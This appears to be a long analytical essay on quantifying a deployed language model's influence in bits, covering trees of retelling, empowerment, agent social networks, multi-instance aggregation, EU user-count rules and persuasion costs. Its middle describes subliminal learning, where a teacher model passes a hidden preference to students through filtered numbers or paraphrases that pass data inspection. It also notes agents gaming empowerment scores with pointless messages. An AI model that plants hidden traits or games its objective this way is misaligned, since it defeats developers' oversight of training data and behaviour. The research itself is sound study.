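A standard model of this situation is broadcasting on a tree, in which one source tells several people, each of them tells several more, and every retelling may introduce an error. *Broadcasting* here means only that each person passes the message to more than one other. *Dissipation of information in channels with input constraints* (2014) recounts a result from 2000 for a yes-or-no message that each person passes to two others. If every retelling reverses the message with probability δ, the people furthest from the source can still jointly reveal something about it, however long the chain, if and only if

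2(1 − 2δ)² > 1

or when δ is below about 15%. The two parts of the formula pull in opposite directions. As in the example of the lease, each noisy step multiplies the information in a single copy by about (1 − 2δ)². Passing the message to two people doubles the number of copies. The message survives if the copies multiply faster than they decay.

If everyone tells b people instead of two, b replaces the 2 in the threshold, and *Robust Reconstruction on Trees with a Growing Alphabet* (2026) notes that the threshold is still exact. With the 30% error of the lease example, (1 − 2δ)² is 0.16, so each person would have to tell at least seven others. If listeners followed what they heard only 55% of the time, as the first readers did with a recommendation, each would have to tell more than a hundred. Ordinary word of mouth about flats reaches far fewer people than that, but a post by someone with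 a large following may reach enough.

Distinctive messages are easier to trace than yes-or-no answers. *Robust Reconstruction on Trees with a Growing Alphabet* studies messages that can take very many values, and uses repeated values in separate branches as evidence about their common ancestor. Two strangers who both prefer flat A may have decided that independently, but if both call it "a quiet pocket of calm", they have probably read the same text.

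### Programs that read the output

Software can pass a message on without error. Suppose a model on an airline's help desk ends each case by writing "refund" or "no refund" in a fixed format. A parser, a program that extracts such entries from text, copies the entry into the customer's record. The billing system, the customer's confirmation email and the monthly statistics all draw on that record, so each receives the full bit. Ten exact copies in a row would preserve the whole bit, whereas a chain of ten people who each reversed the message 30% of the time would leave about 8 billionths of a bit.

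Copying a model's output into more programs adds no information, but it makes the consequences harder to undo, since someone who wants to reverse a mistaken refund may have to correct every copy.

Counting bits can give a misleading measure of influence when a program copies a model's output exactly. Suppose a model writes a random code of ten symbols, each from an alphabet of 32, and a program stores it in a log that nobody reads. Each symbol carries log₂ 32 = 5 bits, and the log keeps all ten, so the model has a capacity of 50 bits over the state of the log. Another model writes "approve" or "deny" to a system that pays a supplier or doesn't, depending on the answer. Its capacity over the payment is 1 bit. If reach is the capacity from a system's actions to the later state of its surroundings, the model that writes to the log has fifty times the reach of the model that controls the payment.

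The flaw is mostly hidden when the readers are people, because they forget nearly everything they read and a page of random symbols barely affects what they do. It is easier to see when the page is saved to a disk, which keeps every symbol.

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) describes the same problem in agents that learn by trying to increase their own empowerment. In one example, a robot watches a dealer turn over cards and can write in a notebook. The robot scores highest by writing random symbols, since the notebook preserves them all. Its score is the number of symbols times the logarithm of the alphabet's size, so ten symbols from an alphabet of 32 give 50 bits, the same as the log.

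He finds a similar result for two agents that take turns sending each other messages. If agent A picks a message at random and agent B answers in a predictable way, for instance by repeating it, A can cause as many different answers as there are messages. With 32 possible messages, A's empowerment is 5 bits per turn, and B can have the same empowerment over A. Both get the highest possible score by exchanging arbitrary messages that accomplish nothing. In the customer-service test, the small models did a milder version of this when they scored well by provoking varied error messages.

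Measuring one step later, at what the receiver does, corrects the figure for the log but not for the two agents. Transfer empowerment works like this, ending the channel at another agent's next action. The log behaves the same way whichever code it stores, so its 50 bits become zero, while the payment system's 1 bit remains. The 5 bits between the two agents also remain, because B's reply does depend on A's message.

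Belikov suggests giving agents a limited supply of energy, so that an agent may decline to answer pointless messages, which lowers the other agent's score. That could work for training, but someone measuring a system that is already running can't change its incentives, and has to choose which part of the world to measure its influence on. If they choose the suppliers' bank balances, the log and the chattering agents both score zero.

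Discounting long codes in general would be a mistake. If the ten symbols name which of a million accounts the payment system should pay, the code controls up to 20 bits of who receives the money (log₂ of a million). The symbols alone don't distinguish this code from the one in the log, so whoever is measuring has to know which system reads them.

### Agents that read other agents

Language-model agents also increasingly read each other's text. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs (2026)* attempts to fit classical models of human opinion, which account for stubbornness and bias, to discussions among these agents. The best place to look for influence outside a laboratory is Moltbook, a social network whose members are all language-model agents that post, comment and vote.

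In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) studied a social network for AI agents when it had more than two million registered agents. They tested whether commenting on a post changes what an agent writes afterwards. For each comment, they took the agent's 20 posts before and 20 posts after, and measured how similar each set was to the post the agent had commented on, using a program that represents a text's meaning as numbers. If that post had influenced the agent, the later posts should have been more similar to it than the earlier ones. Similarity could also have risen because a topic was in the news, so they repeated the comparison with random posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on.

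On average, similarity did not change. Some agents moved closer and others further away, but the random posts produced much the same spread, so there is little sign that posts attracted some agents and repelled others. Agents also did not move towards the kind of post that had earned them the most upvotes. Li and colleagues call this "interaction without influence" and suggest that an agent's writing depends mostly on its underlying model or its initial instructions.

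*MoltNet* (2026), an analysis of 148,000 Moltbook agents over one month, found that hostile posts early in a thread led to more conflict in later replies, and that agents posted more often after one of their posts had received many upvotes.

These findings are compatible because they concern different outcomes. An agent that replies in a thread has the earlier posts in its input, so they can affect its reply directly. They can affect what it writes elsewhere the next day only if it has kept a record of them and uses it. The number of posts can also rise without a change in their topics. But neither study assigned posts to agents at random, so a contentious topic could have produced both the hostile opening post and the hostile replies.

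Moltbook illustrates how measuring reach by counting readers can overstate an agent's influence. If an agent's post draws a thousand comments, a thousand readers have demonstrably processed its text, but evidence from Li and colleagues suggests that the post may not have changed anything they wrote later.

### Models trained on model output

A model's text can also alter other models permanently. Developers routinely train new models on text written by existing ones, and on web text, which increasingly comes from models. A post that a model reads affects one instance while it remains in that instance's input, but training on the post changes the weights, and so the policy of every instance that runs on them.

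One model can pass a trait to another through text that shows no sign of it. In an effect called subliminal learning, a model that prefers a certain animal writes lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists comes to prefer the same animal. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tested how long such a preference lasts.

The researchers trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 90 examples to prefer owls. This teacher then continued 30,000 number sequences. A filter discarded every answer that contained anything except digits, spaces and simple punctuation, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. The new model produced numbers for training the next fresh copy, and so on for ten generations. Only the teacher's training data contained the word "owl".

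Vo and colleagues asked every generation 20 questions that required choosing an animal. The teachers mentioned owls in every answer. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

To convert these rates to bits, suppose half of all such chains start from an owl-loving teacher and half from the unchanged model. One answer from the teacher itself then identifies the kind of chain, so it carries 1 bit. One answer from the first generation carries 0.36 bits, and one from the tenth carries 0.11 bits. Each model starts from the same original and learns only from its predecessor's numbers, so by the data processing inequality, no generation contains more information about the teacher than the one before. The inequality doesn't determine how quickly the information fades, but a loss of 89% over ten generations is slow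 for something the text does not appear to contain.

Testing only a model's answers can also make an influence seem to have died out when it persists in the model's internal activity. Qwen normally runs with a short default instruction, and when Vo and colleagues removed it, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls. Yet on every question, their internal activity was still shifted away from the original model's in the direction of the teachers'. Adding one tenth-generation model's shift to the internal activity of an unchanged copy of the original model made that copy mention owls, even without the default instruction.

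The experiment covers three chains, and Vo and colleagues picked two of the teachers because an unusually large share of their output passed the filter. In a fourth chain, the teacher answered mostly in words, so little of its output was left to train on, and the preference disappeared. The effect also seems to need a teacher and student that share an original model or behave alike, and some researchers find it only with a low-compute form of training that adjusts a small add-on to the weights. The ten-generation result is therefore good evidence that a trait can persist this way, but it tells us little about how often that happens.

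A teacher model can pass a preference to a student model through paraphrased text as well as through numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (2026), the teacher wrote faithful paraphrases of ordinary text, and the student trained on them picked up the teacher's preference. The effect was about as large when the text contradicted the preference as when it was unrelated to it. A developer who checks the meaning of the training data would find nothing wrong with it.

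Larger changes occur when models keep training on model output without new human text. Vo and colleagues review earlier work which found that the output of successive models degrades, known as model collapse, and that mixing in human text can prevent it. Models can also influence later models through people. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite evidence that people's own online writing changed after language models came into wide use, and the next models train on such writing.

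Influence through training is hard to attribute, because a new model learns from billions of documents. One method is to watermark the text in advance by slightly biasing a model's choice of words, which readers don't notice but a program can detect. In a 2024 study that Vo and colleagues describe, Sander and colleagues trained a second model on watermarked text and found the watermark in its output. The signal was too faint for the usual detector but clear in a test designed for it. A developer who watermarks a model's output could test other models for traces of the watermark without knowing how the text had reached them.

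## Adding influence across conversations

Adding up a deployed model's influence in each conversation, measured in bits, gives its overall influence only if the conversations have separate outcomes and the model's reply in each could have varied independently of the others. Otherwise the sum can be thousands of times too large or hundreds of times too small.

### A million separate messages

Suppose a million readers each ask a model which of two proposals, A or B, to support in a referendum. Each reader votes for A with probability 0.55 if the model recommends A and 0.45 if it recommends B, the same probabilities as in the first flat example. Each conversation then has a capacity of 0.0072 bits.

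Write Rᵢ for the recommendation that reader i receives and Dᵢ for her vote. If each vote depends only on that reader's own recommendation, then

I(R₁…Rₙ ; D₁…Dₙ) = H(D₁…Dₙ) − Σ H(Dᵢ|Rᵢ) ≤ Σ [H(Dᵢ) − H(Dᵢ|Rᵢ)] = Σ I(Rᵢ;Dᵢ)

The inequality holds because the joint uncertainty about several votes can't exceed the sum of the separate uncertainties. It becomes an equality when the votes are independent, as they are if each recommendation is chosen independently. The capacities of separate channels therefore add, so a million readers have a combined capacity of 1,000,000 × 0.007226, or about 7,200 bits.

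*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), a paper on simulated agents, describes channel capacity as the highest rate of reliable transmission. The figure therefore means that someone who could pick every recommendation and later read every ballot could use the electorate to send a message of about 900 characters, at 8 bits per character. The readers carry the most information when about half of the recommendations are for proposal A and half for proposal B, so the expected result is a tie.

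### When only the result matters

Ballots are usually secret, and the vote count decides a referendum. If the model recommends A to k of the million readers, the expected number of votes for A is 450,000 + 0.1k, which lies between 450,000 and 550,000. The standard deviation is √(1,000,000 × 0.55 × 0.45), or about 497 votes.

Choosing k therefore means choosing a point on a scale 100,000 votes long, to which the readers add random variation with a standard deviation of about 497 votes. If every point on the scale is equally likely, the uncertainty about the total is about log₂ 100,000, or 16.6 bits. The random variation accounts for log₂(497 × √(2πe)), or 11.0 bits, the entropy of a normal distribution with that standard deviation. The difference is 5.6 bits, enough to distinguish about 50 results. This is approximately the capacity, because spreading the choices evenly is close to the best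 strategy when the variation is small compared with the scale.

The 7,200 bits measure control over who votes for what. Adding up the votes removes more than 99.9% of them, leaving 5.6 bits of control over the result.

If each instance tosses its own coin to decide what to recommend, k has a standard deviation of only 500, which moves the total by about 50 votes. That is a tenth of the readers' own variation, and the information that reaches the total is

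½ log₂(1 + 50²/497²) ≈ 0.0072 bits

Uncoordinated conversations together have the same capacity as one conversation. Adding readers increases the variation in the recommendations and in the readers' own decisions by the same proportion, so the information stays constant. Measured in bits, a million uncoordinated instances have only as much control over the result of a vote as one instance has over one reader's vote.

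The instances can do better without communicating. If a company trains its model to recommend A with probability p, the expected total is 450,000 + 100,000p, and the company gets nearly all of the 5.6 bits by choosing p.

### One recommendation for everyone

Now suppose that every reader gets the same recommendation, R. The votes can't reveal more about R than there was to find out:

I(R ; D₁…Dₙ) = H(R) − H(R|D₁…Dₙ) ≤ H(R)

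A choice between two recommendations has at most 1 bit of entropy, so a million votes together carry at most 1 bit of information about it, just as the two lamps on one switch together carry at most 1 bit about the switch's position.

A thousand readers come close to that limit. They cast about 550 votes for A if the model recommended A and about 450 if it recommended B, with a standard deviation of about 16. Someone who sees the total and guesses that the model recommended the winning proposal will be wrong less than one time in a thousand. The average remaining uncertainty is about 0.003 bits, so the votes provide about 0.997 bits of information about the recommendation.

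An observer learns almost nothing new about the recommendation from additional readers, but each of them is as likely as the first to vote differently because of it. The expected number of votes for A is the sum of each reader's probability of voting for A, whether or not the votes are independent. If recommending A rather than B raises that probability from 0.45 to 0.55 for each of 1,000,000 readers, it adds 1,000,000 × (0.55 − 0.45), or 100,000 expected votes for A.

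| Readers | Capacity if each recommendation can vary separately | Capacity if everyone gets the same recommendation | Extra expected votes for A if the model recommends A to everyone instead of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0072 bits | 0.0072 bits | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.072 bits | 0.069 bits | 1 |
| 100 | 0.72 bits | 0.49 bits | 10 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 bits | 0.997 bits | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 7,200 bits | 1 bit | 100,000 |

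With ten readers, giving everyone the same recommendation conveys almost as much information as choosing one separately for each reader. Ten such noisy votes reveal little about which recommendation was made, so each new vote still adds information. With a million readers, the shared recommendation conveys about one seven-thousandth as much information as separate ones would, but it can change the result by 100,000 votes, while recommendations chosen by separate coin tosses hardly change it.

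### What could have been different

Each of these figures depends on which alternatives one imagines. Because capacity is a maximum, a longer list of possible actions can raise it but never lower it. In the referendum, the list could contain different words, recommendations, policies or models:

| What could have been different | Alternatives | Information about the votes |
|---|---|---|
| The tokens of each reply | Any text at all | Unknown, but at most 1 bit per voter |
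| The recommendation to each reader | A or B, separately for each reader | 7,200 bits |
| The model's policy | 16 versions | At most 4 bits |
| The model that an operator uses | 4 models | At most 2 bits |
| Nothing | One policy | 0 bits |

The first row has no definite figure because nobody knows which texts would sway voters most. If the best possible arguments changed the probabilities to 0.60 and 0.40, the capacity would be 0.029 bits per reader, or 29,000 bits for a million readers. The choice of wording in a thousand-token reply may contain 17,000 bits, but a vote for A or B can convey at most one bit.

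The 4 bits in the third row can be reached. Suppose the 16 versions recommend A to none of the readers, one in fifteen, two in fifteen, and so on up to all of them. Their expected vote totals are about 6,700 apart, more than 13 standard deviations, so the total would almost always identify the version that was running. With several hundred versions, the differences between totals would be too small to detect, and the 5.6-bit limit on the total would apply.

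The last row follows from the same bound, since log₂ 1 = 0. It holds even if the policy recommends A to everyone and A wins by 100,000 votes. Adding "no model at all" to the list makes two alternatives and allows up to 1 bit, but the answer then depends on what readers would have done without the model.

Measuring influence from the messages can give a large figure even when the policy is fixed. Suppose the policy is to recommend A or B with equal probability. Random sampling then varies the recommendation from reader to reader, and 7,200 bits flow from recommendations to votes. These bits are sampling noise, because nobody chose which reader got which recommendation.

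A single policy also covers many questions. If the million readers were split evenly across 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a company could set each answer separately, its policy could convey 1,000 × 0.997, or 997 bits. If every reader asked a different question, it could convey the full 7,200 bits. Reversing all the answers would change the decisions of about 100,000 readers on balance, whether they asked one question, 1,000 or a million.

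Developers probably can't set each answer independently. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes the character the company wants its Claude models to have and which it uses in training them, explains that training a model in even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects. A company that changes a model's answer to one question may therefore change many others, and it has fewer separate choices than there are questions.

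### Several agents in one environment

Researchers have mostly defined empowerment for a single agent, but some have studied it among agents that share an environment. The lamp with a two-way switch shows why individual figures cannot simply be added when a second person operates the other switch. If each person knows the position of the other's switch, each has 1 bit of control, but together they have only 1 bit, so adding their figures counts the same control twice. If neither knows and both flip their switches at random, each has 0 bits, although together they still determine whether the lamp is on.

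*Empowerment*, the introduction by Salge and colleagues, describes the empowerment of agents that share an environment as intertwined. In some situations, as in a zero-sum game, one agent can gain empowerment only when another loses it. In others, agents that each maximise their own empowerment all end up with high empowerment.

Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv (2012), in *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*, worked out what coordination adds. They modelled two agents whose actions, A and B, jointly determine the next state of the environment, S. Information theorists call this a multiple-access channel, and a familiar example is two phones transmitting to one mast. Capdepuy and colleagues compared two maxima:

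Total capacity = max over p(a)p(b) of I(A,B ; S)
Joint capacity = max over p(a,b) of I(A,B ; S)

Total capacity is the most the agents can convey if they choose independently. Joint capacity is the most they can convey if their choices may also be correlated, so it is at least as large as total capacity.

In the referendum, total and joint capacity are both 7,200 bits when measured on individual votes, because independent recommendations already achieve the maximum. When measured on the vote count, joint capacity is 5.6 bits, nearly 800 times the total capacity of 0.0072 bits.

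Capdepuy and colleagues searched about 1.5 million channels with two agents, two actions each and four possible outcomes to find out how large the gap can be. Coordination at most doubled the capacity. They found no exceptions with other numbers of actions and outcomes, but these searches don't prove that none exist.

The referendum fits this pattern if there are only two voters. The capacity from the recommendations to the count is about 0.007 bits if the two recommendations vary independently and about 0.014 bits if they always match. The information depends on the square of the effect on the count. Compared with pushing one voter, pushing two in the same direction doubles the effect and so quadruples its square, while pushing them independently only doubles the average square. With more agents, the advantage of matching recommendations can be much larger than a factor of two, so the result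 for pairs is a poor guide to a model with a million instances.

Capdepuy and colleagues also asked where the additional information comes from. Suppose the agents coordinate by consulting a common source C, such as a plan or an earlier observation, and an observer already knows what C contains. For any particular content of C, the agents' remaining choices are independent, so they can't convey more than the total capacity, and the same is true on average over the possible contents of C. Capdepuy and colleagues therefore say that coordinated agents can't send more "original" information than uncoordinated ones.

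For a language model, C is the policy. Of the 5.6 bits of control over the referendum's result, at most 0.0072 could come from the separate instances. The rest is information about which policy the company gave them or which instructions an operator gave them. If all instances give the same recommendation, they contribute nothing of their own.

The newest formulation treats agents as obstacles to one another. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, use what information theorists call an interference channel. Each agent tries to control its own future state, and every other agent's actions count as noise. With only one quantity to control, and for small disturbances, an agent's empowerment is

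E = ½ log₂(1 + signal / (noise + interference))

Here the signal is the variation the agent's own actions can cause, and the interference is the variation the other agents cause. Each agent's best way of acting depends on how the others act, so the program adjusts one agent at a time until it reaches a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can increase its own empowerment by changing alone.

Shah and colleagues tried this on two simulated pendulums joined by an elastic tendon. When one pendulum was much stronger, it usually swung upright and held the weaker one down. When their strengths were similar, both could end up upright, though each generally had less empowerment than a dominant pendulum. They also simulated a flock of 125 agents that tend to turn the way their neighbours are heading. As the flock aligned, the agents' average empowerment fell, because each lost control over its own direction.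 When every agent tried to maximise its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions.

This kind of measure doesn't capture how much an aligned group can affect the world outside it. Each agent in an aligned flock has little empowerment, but the agents' effects all add up in the same place. Language-model instances that give the same advice are similar. If we apply the formula to the vote count and treat all other conversations as interference, the signal from one instance has a variance of 0.0025 votes², compared with about 250,000 votes² from everything else. That gives about 7 billionths of a bit per instance. Across all million instances, the sum is again 0.0072 bits, which equals the total capacity but not the joint capacity.

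The interference formulation is a better fit for instances whose conversations have separate outcomes. The interference between those instances is zero, so their capacities add. But the formulation was built for agents that control their own states, and Shah and colleagues leave influence over other agents for future work. Transfer empowerment covers such influence, but van der Heiden and colleagues compute it for pairs. Adding it up over a million pairs of instance and reader gives 7,200 bits, whether or not the instances could have given different advice.

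### How alike the copies are

Whether a model's many conversations are better described as one choice or many depends partly on how much its replies vary. Anthropic writes in its constitution that because many people with different needs and intentions send Claude similar messages, Claude's decisions about how to respond are "more like *policies* than individual choices". It suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and ask which response would be best for all of them. Some requests are dangerous enough to refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, while others are harmless enough to grant even if most senders have bad intentions.

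The constitution also says, in a passage on people's ability to think for themselves, that because Claude talks with so many people at once, nudging them towards its own views could affect society much more than one person doing the same. It warns that errors can be "duplicated across conversations" in ways that are harder to correct, in a discussion of when Claude should act on its own initiative.

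When one model replaces many independent advisers with the same error rate, the expected number of people misled stays the same, but the actual number varies much more. Suppose a thousand human advisers answer a question, each with an independent 1% chance of getting it wrong. On average ten give a wrong answer, with a standard deviation of about three. Now suppose a thousand people ask one model, which has a 1% chance of having learned the wrong answer and always gives the answer it learned. The expected number of wrong answers is still ten, but there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of a thousand, so the standard deviation is about 100.

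The same arithmetic applies to refusals. Anthropic notes that people trying to seize power illegitimately have historically needed many others to cooperate, and it wants Claude to see itself as one, or perhaps many, of these "many hands". If a plan needs 20 officials and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If 20 instances of one model do the work instead, and there is a 10% chance that the model's policy is to refuse such requests, the chance that none refuses is 90%, the same as with a single official. However, a policy that reliably refuses would stop the plan everywhere.

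The constitution states what Anthropic wants and why, so it can't show how similar the replies of real instances are. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) gives some direct evidence. The study tested two Claude models from 2025 on 55 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. The questions were chosen because countries disagree most on them, and they cover topics such as attitudes to homosexuality, religion and military rule.

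He first put each question to Claude Sonnet 4 five times in its survey form, with the software's randomness set to its maximum. Of the 47 questions with more than one usable answer, 40 got the same answer every time. Five identical answers to one question would be weak evidence of consistency, since a model that gave its usual answer only 55% of the time would do so about once in twenty tries, but 40 such results out of 47 are much stronger evidence. If the chance of giving the usual answer were the same for every question, it would have to be about 97% to produce this result.

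A model that consistent would have little room for separate choices in the referendum. If it recommended A 97% of the time and B otherwise, each recommendation would transmit about 0.0009 bits to the reader's vote, an eighth of the channel's capacity, and all of it would come from sampling noise.

Pourdavood then rewrote the questions as requests for advice. In one, a parent from a traditional family asks how to respond to a son who has just come out as gay. Pourdavood sent each request once without saying where the writer lived, and once for each of 12 countries, with an added sentence such as "I'm writing to you from Egypt". Another copy of Claude read the replies and rated the attitude behind each one on the survey's scale.

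Naming a country made little difference. The average effect size was 0.108, below the 0.2 that researchers conventionally call small, and no country produced a statistically significant shift. For the 11 countries with suitable survey data, the position behind the advice stayed the same in 407 of 545 comparisons and moved towards the country's own average answer in 83 of the other 138. That is somewhat more often than chance would produce, but Pourdavood notes that the comparisons aren't independent, so the result is less certain than the reported p-value of 0.011 suggests. Each request went out only once per country, so some of the changes must also be ordinary variation between runs.

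The tone of the replies varied more than their content, but even in tone, Claude deferred to the writer's culture in only 3.5% of replies.

This is evidence of redundancy. Replies to similar questions from Sweden, Nigeria and Japan are nearly copies of one choice, so counting each country's conversations as a separate set of bits would greatly overstate what the model conveys. The replies also push readers in the same direction wherever they live. Average opinion on these questions in Bangladesh is far from Claude's, so a reader there could be pushed much further than a reader in Sweden, or might be more likely to dismiss the advice. Pourdavood studied only what the model writes, so his results don't show which happens.

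Replacing the model might not change much either. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, gave answers that correlated at 0.956 with Sonnet's and differed by 0.41 scale points on average, so the two models' effects on readers' values would be hard to tell apart. They differed more on some questions, such as one about casual sex, which Sonnet placed at 5 and Haiku at 7.

The test has several weaknesses as a measure of how alike a model's replies are in general. One sentence naming a country is a faint signal, and a reader who described her family, religion and neighbourhood might get different advice. A copy of Claude scored the replies, although a human who scored 40 of them agreed with it closely. The whole-number scale would hide small shifts. Most importantly, a model's values on divisive topics are probably among the most stable things about it, whereas its advice on a question like which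 flat to rent depends on the details of the flats.

### Which instances to count together

There are at least four ways to combine a model's conversations into one measure, and they differ largely in who or what counts as the agent.

The most cautious method is to count each instance alone. *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Windows on Theory, supports this by noting that instances share no memory and that many exist only briefly to do one subtask, without knowing the larger job. Crediting such an instance with a million readers' worth of control would be a mistake. Counted alone, each instance has 0.0072 bits of influence on the vote.

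This is the right figure for how much influence one reply can have. As a measure of a deployed model's influence, it has the odd result that the model would score 0.0072 bits with one user or a billion. It also holds the other instances' replies fixed while one instance's reply varies, which is hard to justify when the same weights produce them all. Any change in training that leads one instance to recommend B will usually lead the others to recommend B when asked the same question.

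Adding up all the instances solves the problem of scale, since a model with twice as many users has twice the influence. It also accounts for each voter making a real and separate decision. But the 7,200 bits are a maximum over every possible assignment of recommendations to readers, and someone who controls only a shared policy can't choose most of these assignments. A policy can favour readers who mention a certain town, but it can't give opposite advice to two readers who write identical messages, except at random. The sum also gives the highest score to the wrong pattern, in which recommendations cancel out in the result.

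To describe what a developer can bring about, it makes more sense to treat the shared policy as one choice. Under the constitution, Claude should think about its replies in a similar way, and Pourdavood's results suggest that this is accurate for questions about values. The objection is that the figure again doesn't reflect the number of readers. Once a thousand people have followed the same two-way choice, it stays at 1 bit however many more there are. The figure also grows if an analyst lists more possible policies, so two analysts could assign different numbers to the same model while agreeing on all the facts. Instances that run the same weights also don't always share a policy, because operators give them different instructions.

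Despite those problems, bits per policy are more informative than a sum over instances if they are reported with the list of policies and an estimate of how many decisions would change. In the referendum, the choice between recommending A to everyone and recommending B to everyone would be reported as "at most 1 bit, and 100,000 votes", and neither number can be calculated from the other.

The remaining proposal is to add up influence only where instances coordinate, which fits the intuition that a crowd acting on a plan is more powerful than a crowd of strangers. "Coordinate" can mean either that the instances' replies match or that something can arrange them, and these change the number of bits in opposite directions. If the replies match, a million separate votes carry 1 bit instead of 7,200. If something can arrange the replies however it likes, control over the count rises from 0.0072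 bits to 5.6.

The second kind of coordination doesn't require communication, as in the example of the company that trains its model to recommend A with probability p. A rule based only on messages between instances would miss it. The rule is more clearly useful when instances do communicate. Anthropic's constitution describes an arrangement in which one instance of Claude, the orchestrator, sends instructions to others, its subagents, and receives their results. If an orchestrator wrote to a million voters through its subagents, and could decide separately what each voter should read, it could choose any of the assignments behind the 7,200 bits, including those that a shared policy can't produce. It would then be reasonable to treat the orchestrator and its subagents as one agent, and to measure that agent's capacity over whichever outcome matters, the separate votes or the count.

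## Counting people and average effects instead of bits

The 100,000 votes in the referendum example are a number of readers multiplied by a change in probability, a calculation that needs no information theory. Regulators, campaigners and researchers already measure influence in people, votes and average changes in behaviour. These measures avoid some of the difficulties with bits. A count of people rises with the audience even if every reader gets the same advice, and it doesn't depend on how many alternative policies an analyst lists.

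### Headcounts in European law

The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms and search engines, puts extra duties on services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission classed ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine" under the act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that the Commission regards ChatGPT as a hybrid service that qualifies as a search engine because it answers questions partly by searching the web.

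ChatGPT has 159.1 million monthly users according to the Commission's list of designated services, more than Microsoft's Bing (119 million) and fewer than Google Search (364 million), as PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports. OpenAI supplied the ChatGPT figure. The Commission relies on the platforms' own numbers to decide which of them meet the threshold (Euronews, 2025), and the list includes a warning that it does not mean the Commission has endorsed anyone's counting method.

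The 159.1 million figure covers only ChatGPT search, the feature that looks things up on the web, rather than all of ChatGPT. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU* traces it to OpenAI's own disclosure for the six months to 31 March 2026. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT search grows rapidly in Europe* reports 41.3 million monthly users of the feature in the six months to March 2025, and *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) reports 120.4 million in the six months to September 2025. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives the latest count, 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026.

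That is more than a fourfold rise in eighteen months, but it is hard to say how much of it comes from new users. If ChatGPT starts searching the web for questions it used to answer from memory, the count rises without anyone new using it. OpenAI also says that the average is only for complying with the Act and that nobody should rely on it for other purposes.

A second European law, the AI Act, uses a count of businesses. It singles out general-purpose models, such as large language models, that carry "systemic risk". *Recital 111*, on the AI Act Service Desk, gives two grounds for this: very high capabilities, or a significant impact on the EU's internal market "due to its reach". Under Article 51, the Commission can use the criteria in Annex XIII to decide that a model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most capable models (Mishcon de Reya's *Classification of general-purpose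 AI models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the article's wording).

Two of these criteria count users. One is the number of registered end-users. The other, in the copy of the annex published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the market, which the Act presumes once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This threshold is low, since OpenAI counted 4 million developers building on its models in 2025, and one in 400 of them would be enough if those were registered EU businesses with access to the same model. Meeting the threshold does not settle the classification, because the Commission also weighs other criteria, such as the model's autonomy and the tools it can use.

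The presumption depends only on access, so a firm that registers and never sends a request counts the same as an airline that lets the model answer every customer. The airline's customers aren't business users, and may not be registered end-users either.

### What a headcount leaves out

Counting users ignores how much the model affects each one. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a train time once a month counts the same as someone who consults it every evening about whether to leave her husband. The count also leaves out people the model affects indirectly, such as a physician whose prescriptions changed because his patients had used a chatbot.

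Even the number of people exposed depends on where one starts counting. In the Sichuan hospital trial, the hospital sent the chatbot link before 5,828 visits, and patients used it before 998, according to the logs. Both are legitimate counts, though the first is nearly six times the second.

Defenders of the European threshold can reply that the Act uses the count to decide which companies must assess the effects of their services and reduce the risks, not to measure influence. For that purpose, a number that is easy to obtain and hard for a company to dispute is better than an accurate one that takes two years of experiments. I think this is right but incomplete. A headcount does limit direct effects, since a service with 200 users can't directly change the votes of 200,000 people. But for most services the largest possible effect is far above the smallest, and two services with the same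 count can fall anywhere in that range.

### Exposure multiplied by effect

The obvious alternative to counting bits is to multiply the number of people exposed by the average effect on each person. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) did this for political persuasion in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, and also estimated the cost. They use the political scientist John Zaller's two-step account of persuasion, in which a voter has to receive a message and then accept it. Laboratory studies pay people to receive the message, so they measure only the second step.

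To measure acceptance, they ran two survey experiments with 10,417 people. In the first, participants either chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition, or watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and the effect was about 5 points a month later. The second experiment compared a newer Claude model with real campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds on three policies, one of them conservative. The chatbot was again no more persuasive than the human-made material.

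For exposure, they worked out what it costs to put a message in front of somebody:

cost per persuaded voter = cost per exposure / effect per exposure

An unskippable YouTube advertisement costs about $50 per thousand views in an election year, or 5 cents a view. Chen and colleagues assumed that it would have only 1% of the lasting effect it had in the survey, because people at home look away. That reduces the effect from 5 percentage points to 0.05, or 0.0005 voters persuaded per view, so persuading one voter would cost $0.05 / 0.0005 = $100.

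To recruit people to talk to the chatbot, the team first spent $199.74 on Facebook-style advertisements through Meta, which produced 55 conversations. Including about 5 cents for running the model, each conversation cost $3.68, and dividing by a lasting effect of 0.05 gives $74 per persuaded voter. Offering people a dollar to chat lowered this to $53. On Prolific, a site where people take surveys for money, it was $48.

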